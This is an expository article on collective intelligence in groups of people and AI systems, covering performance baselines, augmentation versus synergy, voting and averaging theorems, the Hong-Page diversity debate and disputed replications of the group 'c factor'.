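# What makes groups of people and AI systems competent, and who steers them

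## What is a hybrid collective, and what counts as being smarter than its members?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, make decisions or produce knowledge, in the best case better than its members could on their own. Social psychologists have studied it in committees and classrooms, and biologists in ant colonies. As AI systems have taken over parts of human work, researchers have begun to study groups of people and machines. A *hybrid collective* is a group of at least one person and at least one AI system whose contributions jointly produce a result. Hybrid collectives range in size from a radiologist who reads scans with the help of an image classifier to a company whose engineers direct thousands of AI agents. These agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision.

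A group of people and AI systems can perform badly and still be a hybrid collective. Some definitions, however, require success. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) adopts an older definition of "hybrid intelligence", under which people and machines must achieve better results together than either could separately, and must keep improving by learning from each other. Many real groups would fail that test. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) calls the fit between people and machines "an empirical achievement" that depends on how people interpret the machine's behaviour, divide up the tasks and organise reliance and responsibility. That is a good reason to define a hybrid collective without requiring it to perform well.

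### Three forms

In the simplest large arrangement, one person directs many AI agents. For example, a programmer splits a project into pieces, gives each piece to an agent and checks the results. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that adding agents will increase output but also leave the one person with more to check, so more errors will get through as the agents multiply and delegate further.

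One AI system can also serve many people. An assistant that answers questions from every department of a firm carries information between employees who never talk to each other. Hemmatian and colleagues suspect that such a system spreads information faster but also distorts it and makes it more uniform. The system may also decide who works with whom. McKee and colleagues (2023) had an AI system rearrange the ties among people in a group, and cooperation rose.

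Other groups combine many people and many AI systems in arrangements that keep changing. People take time to form ties, whereas an operator can copy, reset or reconnect an AI agent in moments, and some agents start other agents. The group may therefore end a task with different members than it started with.

### Smarter than whom?

Whether any of these groups counts as smarter than its members depends on the baseline used for comparison. In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla each take a test of 100 yes-or-no questions alone and get 60, 70 and 80 right. A majority vote across their three answer sheets gets 84. When they discuss and answer an equally difficult test together, they get 82. An AI system working alone gets 90, and the three people working with it get 87.

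| Baseline | Baseline score | Three people together (82) | Three people with the AI system (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member (people only) | 70 | 12 better | 17 better |
| Best person | 80 | 2 better | 7 better |
| Three people separately, then a vote | 84 | 2 worse | 3 better |
| People alone, together | 82 | – | 5 better |
| AI system alone | 90 | 8 worse | 3 worse |

The discussion group is smarter than its best member, but it would have done better by voting without discussion. The mixed group beats every purely human arrangement, but it would have scored higher by submitting the AI system's answers.

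Which of these baselines is right depends on the question. The average member is a fair comparison for someone who would otherwise pick a person at random. The best member is a harder and slightly unfair standard, because nobody may know beforehand who that is, and because the highest of several scores usually contains some luck. For deciding whether a meeting is worth holding, the right comparison is the same number of people working separately, with their answers combined by a vote or an average.

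Psychologists who study human groups distinguish between weak and strong synergy. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) defines weak synergy as the group's score minus the average of its members' scores, and strong synergy as the group's score minus that of its best member. In the first experiment, 146 students imagined that they had survived a plane crash in northern Canada and ranked 12 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in 48 small groups. The researchers scored each ranking by its distance from an expert ranking. On average, the groups scored 0.21 points below their average member, which is practically level, and 5.50 points below their best member. Groups varied widely around both figures, and some did achieve strong synergy, but a typical group would have scored higher by using its best member's ranking.

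### Augmentation and synergy

Research on people and AI systems uses a similar pair of terms with different baselines. *Augmentation* means that the combination does better than the people alone. *Synergy* means that it does better than its best part working alone, whether that part is a person or an AI system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, write H for the performance of the human alone, AI for that of the AI system alone and HAI for that of the two combined:

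- Augmentation: HAI > H
- Synergy: HAI > max(H, AI)

With the invented scores, H is 82, AI is 90 and HAI is 87, so the combination shows augmentation but not synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues use "negative synergy" only for a combination that does worse than both H and AI, which here would mean a score below 82.

A combination of people and AI sometimes outperforms both and sometimes only the people. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who used the same interface and the same kind of participants for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI system alone 73%, and the two together 90%. A researcher who had measured only the people and the combination would have reported a success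 in both tasks, and a larger one for the hotel reviews, even though the AI system did better on those without human help.

Augmentation is still the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the choice is then between people working with the AI system and people working without it. Where every option is open, most people who praise human-AI teams assume synergy, since otherwise they would use the person or the AI system alone, whichever performs better.

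To compare experiments that use different tests, researchers use *effect sizes*, which express how large a difference or relationship is in a unit that does not depend on the test. The most important one here is Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean), corrected for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. If scores on the invented test had a standard deviation of 10, the mixed group's g would be about 0.5 relative to the people alone and about -0.3 relative to the AI system alone. A *meta-analysis* statistically combines the effect sizes of many studies into an overall estimate.

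The invented figures are close to the real averages for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = -0.35). The second estimate uses only 171 effect sizes because most experiments didn't test the AI system by itself, and those that did may differ from the rest in other ways.

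### The assembly bonus effect

In 1964 the social psychologists Barry Collins and Harold Guetzkow had already proposed an even stricter standard, the *assembly bonus effect*, in which a group does better than any of its members and also better than any combination of their separate efforts. To meet this standard, the members' interaction has to produce something beyond the sum of what each already knows.

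The best-known evidence for the effect is an exam study by Michaelsen, Watson and Black (1989). Students in real courses took a multiple-choice and true-or-false test individually, then immediately retook it in groups, and both scores counted towards their grades. Of 222 groups, 215 scored higher than their best member.

However, a group can beat its best member on a whole test without any assembly bonus. Suppose Ana knows the answers to questions 1 to 6 on a ten-question test, and Ben knows 5 to 9. Ana, the better of the two, scores 6 alone. If they pool their answers, they score 9, and even if they discard two right answers while discussing them, they still score 7. Tindale and Larson, in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (1992), therefore analyzed such tests question by question, using a baseline called "truth wins", which credits the group with a correct answer if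 at least one member had it right alone. The groups in their data never reached that baseline. From computer simulations based on the 1989 results, they concluded that an assembly bonus was highly unlikely in those results and that the groups had performed much like ordinary groups in laboratory experiments.

Michaelsen and his co-authors replied that the critics had misapplied the simulation, had too little new data and had overrated laboratory groups. Tindale and Larson stood by their position. In 1995 Stasson and Bradshaw also found a bonus in total scores but none on single questions, which supports the critics. However, "truth wins" is a severe standard for a multiple-choice test, because a member who merely guessed right has little to convince the others with. The groups in the 1989 study also had the advantage of seeing every question a second time. The figure of 215 out of 222 is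 good evidence that students pool what they know, but only weak evidence that they produce answers none of them had.

Even the more modest result does not always hold. *To Be or Not to Be Part of a Team* reports that Schmucker and Häseler (2017) and Schmucker and colleagues (2019) each found a sizable number of students who had done better alone than the teams they later joined did.

### What the task allows

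Part of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. The psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how members' contributions combine, and the limit on how well a group can perform differs for each type.

In an *additive* task, members' contributions add up, as when neighbours shovel snow off a street. Three people will nearly always clear more than the best shoveller among them would alone, because there are three of them, so the informative baseline is the sum of what they would clear separately. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart predicted that three people working together with computer aids would be more than three times as effective at a complex problem as one person with the same aids.

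In a *disjunctive* task, the group must settle on a single solution, such as one answer to a maths problem. The group can succeed if one member has the right answer and persuades the others, so it should do at least as well as its best member. An exam is a series of disjunctive tasks, and "truth wins" is the score a group would get if it correctly answered every question that at least one member got right.

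In a *conjunctive* task, everyone has to succeed. Climbers on one rope move at the pace of the slowest, so it makes no sense to ask whether the party is faster than its best climber. A chain of AI agents where each builds on the previous one's output has the same weakness, because one bad step can spoil everything after it. Groups can avoid this limit when the work can be divided and the weakest member can take the easiest part.

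Groups often fall short of what their members' abilities would allow. Psychologists call this gap *process loss* and attribute it to poor coordination and to people trying less hard in a group. Teams may still have an advantage on complex work. Almaatouq, Watts and their co-authors measured a task's complexity by its number of components and the dependencies between them. The University of Pennsylvania's *Can We Predict Whether a Team of Interacting Individuals Will Outperform...* reports that teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals on complex tasks but not on simple ones. Some psychologists claim that a single "collective intelligence factor", or c factor, explains how well a group does across many different tasks, but this is disputed.

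### Aggregation and interaction

*Aggregation* means using a vote, an average or another fixed rule to combine judgements that members made separately. *Interaction* means that members see and respond to each other's contributions before the result is final. The vote among Ana, Ben and Carla was aggregation, and their discussion was interaction.

A vote works well only if the voters make different mistakes. A *correlation* is a number between -1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, and *error correlation* measures how much members are wrong on the same cases. The invented vote reached 84 because the voters often missed different questions. If Ben had missed every question that Carla missed, and Ana had missed every question that Ben missed, the majority would have been right on 70 questions, the same as Ben alone.

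Many procedures lie between a silent vote and an open discussion. *Learning While Deciding in Groups* (Tindale and Winget, 2017) orders them by how much interaction they allow. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's estimates and revise their own, often over several rounds. In a prediction market, people bet on events and learn from price changes, usually with little direct communication. In a judge–advisor system, one person decides after hearing advice. All these procedures face a similar trade-off. Without interaction, a member who knows something important cannot tell the others, but in free discussion influence tends to go to members with status or confidence, who are not always the most accurate.

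Most experiments on people and AI systems have used the judge–advisor form. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, a human made the final decision after receiving input from an algorithm. Tindale and Winget report that in groups of people, judges tend to give their own opinion more than twice the weight of the advice, which almost always makes their decisions less accurate. The procedure, as well as the members, may therefore contribute to poor results from this arrangement.

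### Competence, steering and accountability

All of these baselines measure *competence*, which is how well a group meets a given goal. Ana, Ben and Carla's test score does not show who wrote the test or who could have set a different one. *Steering* a collective means setting or changing its goals, so that a different choice by whoever steers would change what the collective does. A manager who signs off every plan an AI system proposes is not steering if the same plans would go ahead without the signature. Some philosophers add that a well-organised group can be a *group agent*, with beliefs and goals of its own, which makes it even harder to say who steers.

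A group can become more competent while its members lose the ability to steer it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla notice how good the AI system's answers are and begin to copy them without reading the questions. Their score rises from 87 to 90, but whoever configures the AI system now decides what the group answers. If that person gave the system an aim other than answering correctly, the three would carry it out without noticing.

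*Accountability* is the obligation to explain an outcome to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It doesn't have to fall on whoever steers. Ana, Ben and Carla still sign the answer sheet. If the answers are wrong, the examiner will fail them, and the person who configured the AI system may never hear of it.

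## Why can a group's combined judgement beat its best judge?

In the invented test, the majority vote of Ana, Ben and Carla scored 4 points higher than Carla, the best of the three, scored alone. A few simple formulas show when to expect this kind of gain from combining separate judgements.

### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest of these results in 1785. *Condorcet's jury theorem* applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right and that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one of them is right gives no clue about whether another is. If p is above 1/2, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. (The number of voters has to be odd,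 to avoid ties.)

If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. Together these make 0.784. With five such voters the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven it is right 92.2% of the time.

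Adding two voters to one changes the result only if both disagree with the first. They correct a wrong answer with a probability of 0.3 × 0.7² = 14.7% and overrule a right one with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3² = 6.3%, and the difference is the extra 8.4 points. Each further pair of voters helps in the same way, but only when the existing majority leads by one vote.

When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, a majority of eleven about 25%, and a majority of 101 about 2%. Blind guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so voters usually do worse than that only when something misleads them, such as a common misconception. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that voters in democracies have systematic biases of this kind. If he is right,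 the theorem is an argument against majority rule.

Voters also differ in ability, which makes it harder for the group to beat its best member. If the errors of Ana, Ben and Carla (right on 60, 70 and 80 questions out of 100) were independent, their majority would be right on about 78.8, slightly fewer than Carla alone. Ana and Ben overrule Carla only when they both disagree with her, which would happen on average 9.6 times when she was right and 8.4 times when she was wrong. The three actually reached 84 because their mistakes overlapped less than independent mistakes would.

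### Averages

For numerical guesses, the usual way to combine judgements is to average them. The error of the average depends on how wrong the members are and how much they differ:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. This equation is called the *diversity prediction theorem*. The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 125 and 135. Their average is 105, so its squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 900, 100, 625 and 1,225, which average 712.5. The variance is 687.5, and 712.5 − 687.5 = 25.

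Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call the proof elementary. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the squares of the two differences plus a cross term. The cross terms cancel across the group because differences from an average always add up to zero.

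A variance is never negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' average squared error. The equation doesn't guarantee that the group will beat its best member. The group did so in the example, where the best guess (90) was off by 10 and the average by 5, because people had erred in both directions. If the guesses had been 98, 110, 120 and 132, the average would have been 115, with a squared error of 382 − 157 = 225. That is smaller than the members' average squared error of 382, but much larger than the squared error of 4 for the guess of 98.

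The equation also doesn't imply that a group should seek more varied guesses. If the person who guessed 135 had guessed 155, the variance would have risen from 687.5 to 1,062.5. But the average squared error would have risen even more, to 1,162.5, and the average guess would have been off by 10 instead of 5. More diversity helps only if the variance rises by more than the average squared error does. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, accuses the social scientist Scott Page of a basic mathematical error in using the equation to argue for diversity, and stresses that ability and diversity play unequal roles in it. The group must be right if every member is exactly right, but no amount of variance guarantees that it will be.

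### Shared errors

The equation describes guesses that people have already made. To predict how much a group will gain from more members, one also needs to know the error correlation. Suppose that n judges have no tendency to guess too high or too low, that each judge's errors have variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. Then

variance of the average = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

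The formula comes from adding the n variances of the individual judges to the n(n − 1) covariances between them, each equal to rσ², and dividing the total by n². As the group grows, the term containing n shrinks towards zero and the other term stays the same, so the variance can never fall below rσ², which is r times the variance of a single judge.

The same formula shows how many independent judges a group is worth, namely n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. The limit is 1/r.

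| Error correlation r | 5 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | at most 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | at most 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | at most 1.11 |

This matters for AI systems because an operator can run as many copies of a model as the budget allows. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of any number of copies is no more accurate than the average of two independent judges. Adding a different model or a person may then help more than adding another thousand copies, depending on how much their errors overlap with the copies' errors. If all the judges lean in the same direction, the problem is worse than the table suggests, because averaging doesn't remove a shared bias.

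Votes have a similar ceiling. Suppose that on half of all questions every voter repeats the same rumour, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the other half they judge independently and each is right 70% of the time. However many people vote, the majority cannot be right more than 85% of the time, so it never reaches the near-certainty that Condorcet derived for independent voters.

The formula extends to judges of unequal quality. If two judges have independent errors, their plain average beats the better judge as long as the weaker one's error variance is less than three times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7 times. Adding a mediocre second opinion can therefore improve accuracy when the errors are independent but reduce it when they are positively correlated.

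### When people see each other's guesses

Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people learn others' guesses. They recruited 144 students in Zurich, divided them into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing about the others, depending on the question.

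The choice of average mattered a great deal. The population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre, but the mean of the first estimates was 2,644 because a few students guessed far too high. The median (the middle estimate) was 130, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back, was 132. Across all the questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than the individual first estimates in only 21.3% of cases. On a logarithmic scale, the figure was 77.1%. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used logarithms for the rest of their analysis. They had good statistical reasons, but they could also check their choice against the true answers, which a group making a real forecast cannot do.

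When students saw information about other people's guesses, their estimates moved closer together and the group's error fell slightly. Hemmatian and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that social influence raises collective error. The diversity prediction theorem implies that the students' average individual squared error also fell, because the variance of their estimates fell a lot while the error of the group's average stayed about the same.

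The groups lost a reliable sign of their own uncertainty. Lorenz and colleagues ranked the 12 estimates and measured how close the truth lay to the middle of the ranking, from 6 (between the two middle estimates) to 0 (outside the range). Seeing other people's guesses lowered this score by about one point. It also made the students more confident than those who hadn't seen any. Someone who asked such a group for advice would have found a dozen people agreeing closely and confidently on an answer that was no better than before. The effects were weaker for easier questions, and the study used only six questions and students from one university, so it's unclear how common the effects are elsewhere.

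### Does diversity trump ability?

Votes and averages combine judgements that members have already made. Groups can also search for a solution together, with each member continuing where another got stuck. Hong and Page (2004) concluded in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a random selection of solvers can do better than a selection of the best. Page later applied the result to hiring in his book *The Difference* (2007), and advocates of diversity have cited it in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

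The paper contains a computer simulation and a theorem. In the simulation, 2,000 points on a circle have random values between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a high one. Each solver has a list of three step sizes between 1 and 12, such as (1, 4, 11). It checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of the three is higher. In a group, the solvers take turns until they are all stuck. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck in the same places. However, choosing solvers at random lowered individual ability only slightly, because even the worst solver was nearly as good as the best. In one typical run, they scored 84.3 and 87.3 alone.

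The theorem is more abstract. A solver is now any rule that leads from a starting point to a stopping point, and Hong and Page assume the following:

- All solvers agree on the value of every solution, and exactly one solution is best.
- No solver ever moves to a worse solution, and a solver that has stopped gets no further by trying again.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
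- At every solution except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, for which a random group of N₁ solvers outperforms the N₁ best solvers from a separate random pool of N.

Romaniega gives a small example that meets the conditions. The table shows where each solver stops from each of four starting points.

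| Starting point | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 12/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

From a, Solver 1 gets to b and stops. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and Solver 1 can then finish at d. All three together always reach d, whereas any number of copies of Solver 1 would still stop at b. Solvers 2 and 3 together average 13/16, so two weaker solvers beat the best one. Romaniega writes that a group without Solver 1 could not outperform it here, but that is wrong if one compares average values, as the theorem does.

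### The objections

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that Hong and Page's theorem was false as published. If two solutions have the same value, one solver can move from the first to the second and another can move back, so the group can keep moving without improving. Ruling out ties between solutions fixes this, but Romaniega found another gap. Hong and Page wrote that without such ties there is always a single best solver if all starting points are equally likely, but two solvers can still have the same average score. In Romaniega's counterexample, the two best solvers complement each other perfectly, and no group can beat them.

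Thompson's more serious objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial. She illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls of the die select the "diverse" group, which will almost certainly include all six solvers and so, by assumption, will always find the best solution. The other group is the best fifty solvers from 10,000 rolls. These will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best solver, which by assumption sometimes fails and gains nothing from its copies. The diverse group wins because it contains every solver, including the best one. An employer cannot hire fifty people from six applicants, so Thompson thinks the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

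Romaniega removes the copies and the random draws and obtains the main conclusion in a few lines. All the solvers together outperform the best one because the assumptions guarantee that the group always succeeds and that the best solver sometimes fails. The assumptions also imply that a large enough random group will always agree unanimously on the right answer, which is hard to believe of any real committee. Just as oddly, they imply that a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would get no further with a hard problem than one, although in reality the copies could divide the work. Assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic lead to a theorem in which ability trumps diversity.

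Hong and Page had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that the best group consists of identical solvers only because they had simplified the theorem to a finite set of solutions, and that in a more general version the group's members are merely similar. In a response printed with an article by the student journalist Josh Hedtke, Page described the theorem as a set of sufficient conditions and conceded in the title that ability can trump diversity. Daniel Kuehn replied to Thompson in 2017 that her objections do little damage to the way political theorists use the result, according to Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. His reply may hold for the modest claim that the best individuals don't always form the best team, but it doesn't justify using the theorem as proof that diverse teams are better.

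The strongest reply to Thompson concerns her claim that the random groups in the simulation won because they were random, not because they were diverse. When she built groups with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median random group. But Hong and Page's score compares step sizes position by position, so it counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both contain the same three steps. Grim, Singer and colleagues instead built groups whose members covered as many different step sizes as possible. These groups clearly outperformed random ones, which supports Hong and Page's explanation. Singer also answered Thompson in a separate paper.

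The same researchers found that the result depends heavily on the problem. With nine solvers per group and entirely random values, the group of randomly chosen solvers won on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes, their term for the circles of values. But the best solvers on such a landscape are merely lucky, and their steps work no better than others on the next one. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points more alike, so that success on one landscape began to predict success on another, groups of the best solvers took a small lead. The random groups regained the advantage when solvers had a wider choice of step sizes.

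Simulations cannot show which of these cases a real team resembles. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates and analyses Hong and Page's models, and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. But Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics are wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

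One part of the argument holds for any group whose members agree on which solutions are better and can take over from one another. As Hong and Page point out, such a group gets stuck only where all its members would get stuck. A weaker member who gets stuck in different places can therefore help a stronger one, as Solver 2 helps Solver 1. The rest of the argument depends on Hong and Page's assumptions. The large random group always succeeds because they assume that, for every imperfect solution, somebody can improve it. The group of the best solvers falls short because they assume that the pool is large enough to fill this group with copies of the single best solver, and that extra copies add nothing. A company choosing between job applicants can't count on either result, because its applicants are all different people and there may be problems that none of them can solve.

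## Is there a general intelligence of groups, and has the finding been replicated?

The formulas for votes and averages deal with one judgement at a time. Researchers have also studied whether a group that does well on one task tends to do well on quite different ones, as individuals do on mental tests. If so, a company could use a short test to predict how well a team would handle unfamiliar work.

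The c factor, a single score that some psychologists propose as a measure of a group's general intelligence, compares groups with each other, not with their own members. A team could therefore have the highest c score of the teams tested and still do worse than its best member working alone.

### How factor analysis works

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every kind of mental test, and the idea of individual intelligence is based on it.

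*Factor analysis* is a statistical method for summarising such patterns. It starts from the correlations between all the tests and looks for a few hidden variables, called *factors*, that could account for them. In the simplest version, the first factor is the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. A test's *loading* is its correlation with a factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. ("Explains" is meant statistically here. It implies nothing about causes.)

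If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, and r is positive, then

share of variance explained by the first factor = [1 + (k − 1)r]/k

The first factor can explain about 40% of the variance even when the correlations between tests are quite modest. With a correlation of 0.28, it explains 42% if there are five tests and 52% if there are three. Even with five uncorrelated tests it explains 20%, and in a small sample chance will push that figure up.

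### The 2010 experiments

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied this method to 699 people working in groups of two to five. It defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks.

In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The researchers measured each member's individual intelligence, then gave the groups five tasks: brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, making moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing a text together. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer. The average correlation between the five tasks was 0.28. The first factor explained 43% of the variance and the second only 18%. In individual intelligence tests, the first factor usually explains 30 to 50%.

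A group's c score, calculated from the five tasks, correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The correlation was only 0.18 for the average intelligence of its members and 0.13 for the intelligence of its most intelligent member, and neither of these was statistically significant.

The second study used 152 groups, a different test of individual intelligence and a wider range of tasks. The first factor explained 44% of the variance and the second 20%. The final task this time was an architectural design problem. Individual intelligence predicted the results of 63 people who did it alone (r = 0.33). For groups, c was a significant predictor, but the average intelligence of the members was not (r = 0.18).

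Woolley and her co-authors then looked for features of a group that went with a high c score.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Members' average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Variance in the number of speaking turns | −0.41 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Members' average individual intelligence | 0.15 |
| Highest individual intelligence in the group | 0.19 |

The measure of social sensitivity was a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people judge someone's mental state from a picture of the eyes alone. The figure for speaking turns comes from a subset of groups who wore recording badges. Those groups did worse when a few people dominated the conversation. Women scored higher than men on the eyes test, which seemed to account for most of the effect of having more women in a group. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

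These correlations are small. Social sensitivity explains about 7% of the variation in c between groups (0.26 squared). The first study, with 40 groups, was also too small to show that members' intelligence hardly matters. Its correlation of 0.19 between average intelligence and c is compatible with a true value from about −0.13 to 0.47. The combined estimate of 0.15 is more precise, with a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.29.

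### The first reanalysis

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and concluded that the evidence for a c factor was generally weak. One of their objections was that the factor explains little of the variance in many of the tasks. In the first 2010 study, for example, the c score correlated 0.86 with the visual puzzles and 0.80 with typing, but only 0.42 with moral judgement and 0.38 with brainstorming. Squaring these figures shows that c explained 74% of the variance in the puzzles but only 14% in brainstorming. The overall figure of 43% is an average across tasks that differ widely, and even the low figures are inflated because each task contributes to the c score.

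Credé and Howardson also argued that two statistical artefacts may have inflated the correlations between tasks. First, some participants apparently made little effort. A group with an idle member will do badly on every task, so its scores will be low together even if the tasks require unrelated abilities. Second, the data are *nested*, meaning that all of a group's scores come from the same people, whose abilities affect each score. Credé told the World Economic Forum (2017) that group dynamics are too complex for one general factor to predict a team's effectiveness, and that leadership, communication and decision-making skills are separate influences.

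In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the critics had misinterpreted the loadings and that the data did not support explaining the results by members' effort and abilities. They agreed with the critics that researchers needed better measures.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a review that is sceptical of the c factor, gives some support to the reply's point about the loadings. Rowe, Hattie and Hester calculated that the c factor explained on average 30% of the variance in the tasks used to measure it, whereas some methodologists ask for at least 50%. However, an individual intelligence test that Rowe had given to 85 people also reached only 30%, so anyone who rejects the c factor on this ground alone would have to reject that test too.

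How much the objection about effort matters depends on what the c factor is used for. A team with an idle member does worse at most tasks, and a manager who only wants to forecast performance may not care why. The objection matters more if c is meant to measure ability, because a difference caused by effort might disappear if the participants had a stronger reason to try.

### Who finds the factor

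Rowe, Hattie and Hester collected 14 studies with 19 separate samples and 1,359 groups. Woolley or one of her collaborators had worked on 12 of the samples, and all their attempts to reproduce the c factor succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed completely or in part.

The independent replications failed in different ways. Alan Dennis and Jordan Barlow studied groups that communicated online by text and found that groups that did well on one task were no more likely to do well on another, according to LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found a strong first factor but attributed it to the members' individual intelligence. Their result contradicts both the claim that groups have an intelligence of their own and the claim that performance on different tasks is unrelated.

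Text communication probably doesn't fully explain the split, because Woolley's team also found a c factor in online groups. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014), the first factor explained 49% of the variance in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that worked online. The choice of tasks may matter more. Independent researchers have mostly built their own sets of tasks, and Barlow and Dennis used only three, plus a fourth as a check. A later comparison of studies suggests that a single factor appears only when the tasks have clear solutions.

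Flexible analysis could also produce such a split. Researchers choose which tasks to include, how to score them and which participants to exclude, and these choices can push a result towards what they expect. According to Rowe and colleagues' 2021 review, about 80% of the studies also had too few groups to reliably detect correlations of the expected size. This makes the independent failures weaker evidence against the c factor, but small samples alone should have produced some successes and some failures on both sides.

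The review also tested how well c scores predict performance on tasks outside the original test. Across 857 groups, the average correlation was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), half the 0.52 found for checkers in 2010. Results varied widely between the studies in this average, and all but one of those studies came from Woolley and her collaborators.

Members' average intelligence was an even weaker predictor of group performance, with a correlation of 0.06 across 366 groups. Three earlier meta-analyses, which covered many more kinds of group work, had found an average correlation of 0.28. The advantage of c in this comparison therefore comes from a few studies in which individual intelligence predicted unusually little. Rowe, Hattie and Hester add that the comparison favours c because it uses scores from group tasks to predict results on other group tasks. A member who says little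 all afternoon lowers the group's c score and its later result, but not the average of the members' intelligence scores. Rowe and colleagues advised organisations to keep using individual intelligence tests until there is better evidence for c.

### The largest set of data

A few weeks after that review appeared, Woolley's side published much more data. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted performance on a range of other tasks. (The number of groups is almost the same as in the review by Rowe, Hattie and Hester, but that is a coincidence.)

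The new analysis was not an independent replication. Woolley and Thomas Malone co-wrote both it and the 2010 paper. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that all 22 studies were the research team's own and used the same set of online tests, developed at MIT. It also points out that the analysis left out other researchers' published studies, most of which had reached different conclusions. About half of the 22 studies had already been published, so the two 2021 papers probably include some of the same groups, and their totals can't simply be added together.

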